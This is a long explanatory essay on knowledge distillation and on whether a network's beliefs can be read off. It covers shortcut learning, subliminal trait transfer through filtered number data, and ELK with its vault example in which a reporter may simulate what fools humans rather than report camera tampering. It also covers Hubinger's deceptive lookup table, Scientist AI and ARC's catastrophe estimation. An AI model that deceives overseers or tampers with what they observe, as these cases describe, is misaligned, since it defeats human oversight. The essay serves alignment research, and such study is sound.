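In one of their tasks, the input is a string of bits. Part of the string selects a few "hard" bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The teacher learned this rule from data in which it was the only way to get the answer. The student's training strings could also contain a shortcut, a couple of "easy" bits with the same parity as the hard ones. The student never learned the rule if every string had the shortcut. Otherwise it learned the rule eventually, but more slowly the more common the shortcut was.

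Suppose the hard bits are 1, 0, 1 and the easy bits are 1, 1. Both sets have an even number of 1s, so the teacher and student both answer "even". If the easy bits change to 1, 0, the teacher still answers "even", but a student that reads the easy bits answers "odd". The teacher's rule correctly predicted this student's answers on all the training strings, even though the student had learned a different rule.

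Something similar happened with images that each contained a photograph, a picture of clothing and a patch of random pixels, any of which could reveal the class. When the clothing and the patch always agreed in the student's data, a student could learn to use the clothing even though its teacher used only the patch. Wu and colleagues trained students to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, which sometimes helped. They warn that their results depend on the dataset and shouldn't be treated as general.

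### Abilities and traits outside the training data

A teacher can have abilities that its outputs don't reveal. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove an unwanted ability from a network, but often the network only stops displaying the ability, and a little more training brings it back. Work in 2025 on distillation after unlearning found that the student lacked abilities still latent in the teacher. This is expected, because training a student only on outputs doesn't teach it abilities those outputs never require. Whether distillation kept the model therefore depends on whether the teacher's model includes abilities the teacher no longer uses.

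The opposite can happen too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. The researchers instruct a language model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

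Cloud and colleagues also have a theorem about a simplified case in which teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step d on some task. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs, on inputs that may have nothing to do with that task. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student minimises the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, and the overlap between the two steps is proportional to

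d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Averaging over many inputs doesn't change this. So the student never moves against the teacher's step and, for small enough steps, it doesn't get worse at the teacher's task.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for cats is a. Training on cats raises the teacher's a to 1, so its output on number prompts also becomes 1. The student still has the starting weights, so it outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher on numbers raises a and b equally, because they affect that output equally. At a = b = 0.5, the student matches the teacher on numbers and has half the teacher's preference for cats. In a network with different starting weights, raising a might reduce the preference for cats, so the same training would have the opposite effect.

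The overlap can also be zero. If the output on number prompts were just b, the teacher's training on cats wouldn't change it, and the student would learn nothing about cats. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will spread. It also covers only one step of direct matching, whereas the experiment trains the student for many steps on filtered text. The teacher in the experiment has the same weights as the student but different instructions.

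Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. The effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, a student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. The student had been trained with a standard opening text that began "You are Qwen". When the researchers left this text out of the test, the figure dropped to 12.9%. The effect is more reliable in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies.

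A love of wolves doesn't follow from any sensible model of number sequences, so these students' resemblance to their teachers far outside the training data does little to show that distillation keeps the model. In the theorem, the preference spreads because student and teacher start from the same weights. Stanton's students got no benefit from sharing their teacher's initial weights, probably because the teacher had moved far from them during training. So what a student inherits can depend on its starting weights as well as on its teacher's answers.

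### Why distillation can be cheaper than learning

One might think that distillation is cheap because the student takes over a finished model. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a simpler explanation. In his theory, the person doing the distilling has the teacher's weights and random inputs, and wants a student that disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The method may fail with probability δ. If the available students can match every possible teacher as closely as one likes, the number of inputs needed is at most a constant times

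ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this expression is about 300. The same number of random inputs is enough to check a single finished student, because a student that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The bound doesn't grow with the number of possible teachers or students, and it holds even where learning from labelled examples would be impossible. It doesn't come with a fast algorithm, but Boix-Adserà gives one for networks that implicitly compute a decision tree, as long as their activations represent the steps of the tree linearly.

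The saving comes from having the teacher's weights, which give the right answer for any input. The theorem requires the student only to agree with the teacher on inputs like those used for distillation, not to have the teacher's model. By that standard, Wu's student that reads the easy bits succeeds completely.

### Distilling long reasoning into short answers

Language models now go through a cycle much like AlphaZero's. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers distils successful chains of thought back into the network. Researchers can also train a student model on the final answers alone, so that it learns to reply without writing any steps.

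The limits on a single pass then apply. If a kind of problem needs more computation than one pass can do once it is long enough, the student can't match its teacher at every length, even with a perfect copy of the model.

Even when a student writes out its reasoning, it may not reason like its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares students with their teachers on mathematical reasoning and other language tasks. Distillation improved the students' performance, but their reasoning often differed from the teacher's. Agreement with the teacher was only weakly related to how well a student performed.

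### An experiment with changed rules

The chess results most strongly support the view that distillation keeps the model and changes the inference, because those students handle new positions and Leela's network contains traces of the rules. Wu's students are the clearest evidence against it. But no experiment described here changes the teacher's model and checks whether the student's answers change with it, as a test of Bayesian transfer would.

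The counter game shows what such an experiment could find. Suppose the remainder student also receives the largest number of counters a player may take. It adds 1 to this number, divides the number of counters in the pile by the result, and takes as many counters as the remainder, or one counter if the remainder is 0.

| Player | 23 counters, take 1, 2 or 3 | 5 counters, take 1 or 2 | 5 counters, take 1, 3 or 4 |
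| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher with the rules | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Student with a table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Student with remainders | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The remainder student handles a larger pile and one change of rule, but a rule with a gap exposes its shortcut. If it were tested only on the first two games, it would seem to have the teacher's whole model.

For chess, one could train a network on an engine's choices in several variants, with the rules in force as part of the input. One variant might ban castling and another the pawn's opening double step. The test would combine the two bans for the first time, using positions where the engine's best move under both bans differs from its best move in every training variant. One could also train networks on a second engine with a different evaluation, to see whether each network repeats the mistakes of the engine it was trained on.

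If a student follows the new combination of rules and makes the same mistakes as its own teacher, the teacher's model, including its evaluation, predicts the student well. If the student follows the rules but makes the two teachers' mistakes equally often, it probably learned the rules without the evaluation. If it keeps playing the moves that were best in the variants it knows, it never learned the rules as something that could change separately from the moves.

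## What the ambiguity means for reading a network's beliefs

If a network performs inference on a model, its beliefs are the posterior probabilities it computes for the hidden facts. If two models fit the network but disagree about those facts, it isn't clear which beliefs the network has.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives the first part of a camera's video and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan can also make the video look good by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor seems to know about the trick, since it predicts the resulting video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK,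 is the problem of training a network to report what it knows in cases like this.

### A predictor that uses a Bayes net

To test possible solutions, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor performs inference in a Bayes net, the same kind of causal graph as in the medical models. The predictor sets the nodes for the plan and the first part of the video, computes a joint distribution over the other nodes, and reads off the rest of the video. People use a different net, with nodes such as the diamond's location. The predictor's net might instead have a node for each point in space, representing what is there.

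A second part of the network, the *reporter*, learns to answer questions using the predictor's internal values. People train it on cases simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into nodes in a human's model, for example by checking each point in space for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool the person.

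The authors expect real predictors to be messier than this, but they want a solution that works even in simple cases. In later comments they added that Bayes nets aren't essential to the problem. Another simple test case is a predictor that stores sentences and performs logical operations on them. They also pointed out that people would have only a large neural network to inspect, though its computation might be well described as inference in a Bayes net.

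In the test case, then, the authors choose the net, but for a real predictor someone would have to find it, and several might fit. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that the camera will show the diamond. In one net, the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.9 and the camera always shows the truth. In another, the diamond stays with probability 0.2, and a thief who takes it leaves a convincing image behind 7/8 of the time:

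0.2 + 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.9.

We would say the diamond is probably there if we translated from the first net, and probably gone if we translated from the second. A net of the first kind fits any predictor of the video, because we can always define the diamond as present exactly when the camera shows it. It is also the easiest to translate, so if we chose the simplest translation among the nets that fit, we would tend to pick a net that cannot represent tampering.

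The inside of the network may rule out the net with the accurate camera. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but one informal sign they give is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and the network predicts better because of this. Suppose one unit becomes active whenever someone tampers with the camera, and changing the unit's value changes the predicted video. The net with the accurate camera gives no reason for such a unit to exist. We could find this unit without working out the rest of the predictor's net.

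#### Questions on which the nets agree

We can read a network's belief about a question without identifying a unique model, as long as all the remaining candidate models give the same answer. For example, the three-state and four-state versions of Mess3 give the same probability that the machine is in an A-favouring state.

The three-stage sensor network's estimate of the displacement is the same whether its model has a noise variance of 1 or 2. But the noise throws a reading off by more than 2 units about 5% of the time under the first model and 16% under the second. We can therefore read off the network's estimate of the displacement, but not its estimate of how noisy the sensor is.

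Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. This helps because the sensible nets are more likely to agree on such questions. Other questions may have no good translation even if we know the predictor's net exactly. In their example, people who think that miasma causes flu question an AI system that models flu in terms of viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system should probably say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma, but it should say that miasma was absent if a poisoner attacked the guests. They regard where exactly to draw the line as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

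#### Honesty relative to a model

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about which of the two reporters training produces when developers reward answers that match their own best guess. Suppose the developers' guesses are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation that training never includes. A training method with no preference among networks that perform perfectly in training may then produce one that predicts the developers' guesses instead of one that reports its own beliefs. If the developers instead make mistakes during training that a network can learn to predict, every fully capable network will predict their guesses.

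For example, an engineer might label simple programs as correct or faulty without mistakes. A network trained on these labels could learn either to detect faults or to predict what the engineer would say. The two possible networks would give different answers only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem doesn't rule out every solution. Real training methods are biased toward some networks, for instance ones that are simple in certain ways, but nothing guarantees that these biases favor the honest network. Developers could also use evidence from inside the network.

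Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the network's subjective model. This definition assumes there is one such model. In the vault example, "the diamond is there" is an honest answer under the first net and a dishonest one under the second. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the network and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and they ask what would count as an honest answer if a question's variable corresponded to nothing in the network's model.

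### Knowing at least as much under every reading

One response is to stop looking for the network's true beliefs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation and asks for an overseer who is better informed than the computation under each of them. The overseer might be a person assisted by AI systems.

He gives several ways to ascribe beliefs. We could assume a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its move that it expects a certain line of play to succeed. We could also assume it is trying to look human, and infer what it believes about human players. Or if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, we might say the program knows the number is prime.

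To compare two sets of beliefs, Christiano takes the point of view of a third party, such as us. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ those we ascribe to the computation, and E our own. The overseer *dominates* the computation if

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂. Roughly, we would go along with the overseer's answer even after hearing the computation's. For the vault, let X be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. If we learn that the overseer says 20% and the computation 90%, our own probability should be 20%. An overseer is *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation in this way under every reasonable ascription, with the overseer's resources allowed to grow with the computation's complexity.

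This approach handles both nets for the vault without choosing between them. If the net with the thief is a reasonable reading of the network and we would expect its beliefs to be accurate, the overseer has to know about the thief. A far-fetched reading does little harm, because we wouldn't expect its beliefs to be accurate and so wouldn't prefer them to the overseer's.

But the overseer may have to know a lot. If a computation simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice is in the room, we might say the computation has beliefs about what Alice will do next. The overseer would then need to work out how the positions of atoms relate to people's behaviour. Christiano lists several practical schemes for building such an overseer, but thinks none is plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

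He also doesn't define "reasonable" formally. His guideline is that the ascription itself shouldn't perform the difficult part of the computation. The same condition rules out the tide model and a very powerful alignment map.

#### The lookup table

Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* considers a system that deceives its programmers. The system has hidden beliefs that they would want to know about, so its stated beliefs fail the test. If we replaced the system with a lookup table of all its outputs, the table would contain no reasoning to which we could ascribe hidden beliefs. If we considered only what happens inside the table, we might conclude that it is safe, even though it takes the same deceptive actions.

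Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something similar to an enormous table, though nobody expects a real AI system to be one. As the game with counters showed, a student can reproduce its teacher's moves without keeping the reasoning behind them. Hubinger suggests that we also ascribe to a system the beliefs of whatever helped create it. But then even perfect tools for examining a finished network might not be enough, because people would also have to understand how it was trained.

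Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that we should instead compare the overseer with the training process that produced the table. This comparison makes the network's history matter, as in the example of the two laboratories. It also makes the overseer's job harder, because training a large network takes far more computation than the network uses to answer a question.

### Building a model that people can read

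Another of Christiano's proposals, *learning the prior* (which others call *imitative generalisation*), avoids the question of which model a trained network uses by having people build a model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the proposal to his concern that neural networks have the "wrong universal prior". Many functions fit the training data, and training may select one that people would not consider plausible.

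In a simple version, the model is a set of notes z, which might be a very long text. A search looks for the notes that maximise

log prior(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z),

where the sum is over the training examples. The prior is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. The other term is the probability that people who accept the notes would give to the right answer y for the input x. People can't judge millions of examples themselves, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. The best notes then guide the answers to new questions.

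The cough example shows what the prior contributes. Suppose one set of notes describes the original cough model and another describes the altered one, in which almost half of healthy patients cough. The second term can't distinguish them, but a doctor who finds the altered model implausible would choose the original. If the disease later spreads to 5% of patients, a coughing patient has a 32% chance of having it under the original model and about a 10% chance under the altered one. Anyone can see which notes produced the answer and change the relevant number.

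The ambiguity hasn't disappeared, but people resolve it openly with their own prior. A doctor with bad judgement could choose the wrong notes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more serious problem, *ontology mismatch*. The notes that predict best may not mention diamonds or robbers at all. People could then see the entire model and still not know how to find the diamond in it. They compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our own universe. We might eventually work out which parts of the code correspond to tables and people, and the answer might be obvious once we found it, but they want a procedure for finding such correspondences in any model.

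In this scheme, the networks that imitate human judgement also do the inference. They may imitate people well on ordinary notes but badly on the strange ones that an extensive search finds. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues also want to build the model deliberately, but they rely more on neural networks. Their *Scientist AI* proposal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has two parts. A world model approximates a posterior over causal theories of the world, and a separate *inference machine* uses it to answer questions. The inference machine is a neural network that amortises inference and can do some extra computation at run time to improve an answer. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's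 short-term plans use neural networks for both parts.

In this design, people decide in advance which part is the model and which does the inference, so they can measure how faithful the second is to the first. They could compare the inference machine's answers to a few hundred questions with those of a slow sampling method, much as Walecki's group did for its diagnostic network. Good agreement would be reassuring for similar questions but less so for kinds that were rare in training. Agreement also wouldn't settle what the world model's variables stand for, because a neural network computes the world model's probabilities too.

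#### The 2026 theory

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version in which the division is less sharp. A network called the *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its target is the exact posterior given a prior and a fixed dataset. It can answer directly or average over further statements that an *Explainer* proposes.

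Suppose the Predictor directly gives a 2% chance that someone has tampered with the vault's camera. The Explainer then proposes the statement "a stranger opened the camera last night". The Predictor gives this a 30% chance, and puts the chance of tampering at 50% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The average is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164.

The two answers, 2% and 16.4%, can't both come from exact inference on one model. Training penalises such contradictions, but a network with consistent probabilities can still use a model that leaves out the thief.

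Bengio and colleagues rewrite most of the training text as reports of who said what, so that the Predictor doesn't merely imitate people. "The drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works". The statement that the drug really works is then a hidden cause, which the Explainer must always include when explaining why the author wrote that.

The identifiability problem arises here too. Suppose ten authors write that the drug works. They might write this because it does work, or because saying so is fashionable. If both hidden causes make the reports equally likely, we can't tell from the reports alone which cause the Predictor has attached to the words "the drug works". Measurements from a trial could distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues include direct measurements in the dataset, and they expect real causes to be the better explanation because one real cause can explain many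 reports from different sources. They say this premise needs empirical testing, particularly in fields with few direct measurements.

The accuracy results hold in the limit of enough computation. The Predictor's probabilities for observable statements converge to the exact posterior. For statements that nobody can observe, such as the one about the drug, the results show only that the Predictor can determine whether the posterior lies inside or outside a given range.

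They also prove a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. Among Predictors with similar training loss, let R be the largest share that would be dangerous if training had no influence on the choice, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. The probability of getting a dangerous one is then at most

C × R.

As an invented example, suppose one in a billion possible Predictors is dangerous (R) and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common (C). The probability of getting a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They haven't measured either quantity. The bound also doesn't cover harm from ordinary prediction errors, so it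 limits only one way the Predictor could depart from the posterior.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test a trained Predictor. It gives requirements for rewriting the text but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also accept that they haven't fully solved ELK, since the Predictor might have beliefs that it can't express in language. In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the organisation developing Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. It is still unknown whether the amortised network stays faithful to its target.

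### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards an approach that may not need to identify a model. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's own account of the plan, ARC aims to use a network's weights and a description of its inputs to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Developers would then train the network to lower this estimate.

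For example, we can calculate the average output of a single ReLU unit without running it on any input. Suppose the unit receives the total 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The total is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. The average of max(0, t) for a Gaussian t with mean 0 is t's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the unit's average output is about 5 × 0.399 ≈ 2.0.

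In later layers the totals are no longer exactly Gaussian, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track *cumulants*. The first two kinds are the means and covariances, and the higher ones describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method calculates each layer's approximate cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more of them usually gives a better estimate but takes longer.

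For networks with polynomial activation functions, width n and a small enough target error ε, they prove that the running time of their best method grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which are the ones that matter for safety. Seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once typically takes about a million samples.

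These networks had random weights, though. Training adds structure, and the estimates can be badly wrong if the method ignores it. The center hopes to observe this structure as it forms and give it to the estimator as "advice". Waiting until after training might be too late, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The researcher calls this part of the plan half-baked and says the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

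#### Whether the split is still needed

The estimate doesn't depend on how we divide the network into a model and an inference procedure. If two such pairs fit the same function f, f has the same average output and failure rate under both. Two pieces of advice could describe the structure differently, as long as both lead to accurate estimates.

Part of the model still matters when we average over inputs, because an average requires a distribution over them, which is the q that we could choose freely for fancy models. Two of the sensor models fit the same network but disagree about how spread out the readings are, so they would give different rates of large outputs. The center plans to learn this distribution from ordinary samples. The researcher considers this safe because nothing has shaped the natural world to fool us, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so.

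Defining a catastrophe can also require a model. The network's output is enough to identify a catastrophe defined as printing a forbidden word. But if the catastrophe is the loss of the diamond, someone has to connect the output to the vault, and the choice between the honest camera and the thief matters again. The plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, but the researcher writes that the center has spent very little time on this recently.

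The center's older idea of *mechanistic anomaly detection* would face the ambiguity more directly. It aims to flag cases in which a network's output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when the video shows a diamond because of tampering, so it would have to tell one reason from another inside the network. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the center has mostly put it aside while it works on why networks get a low loss.
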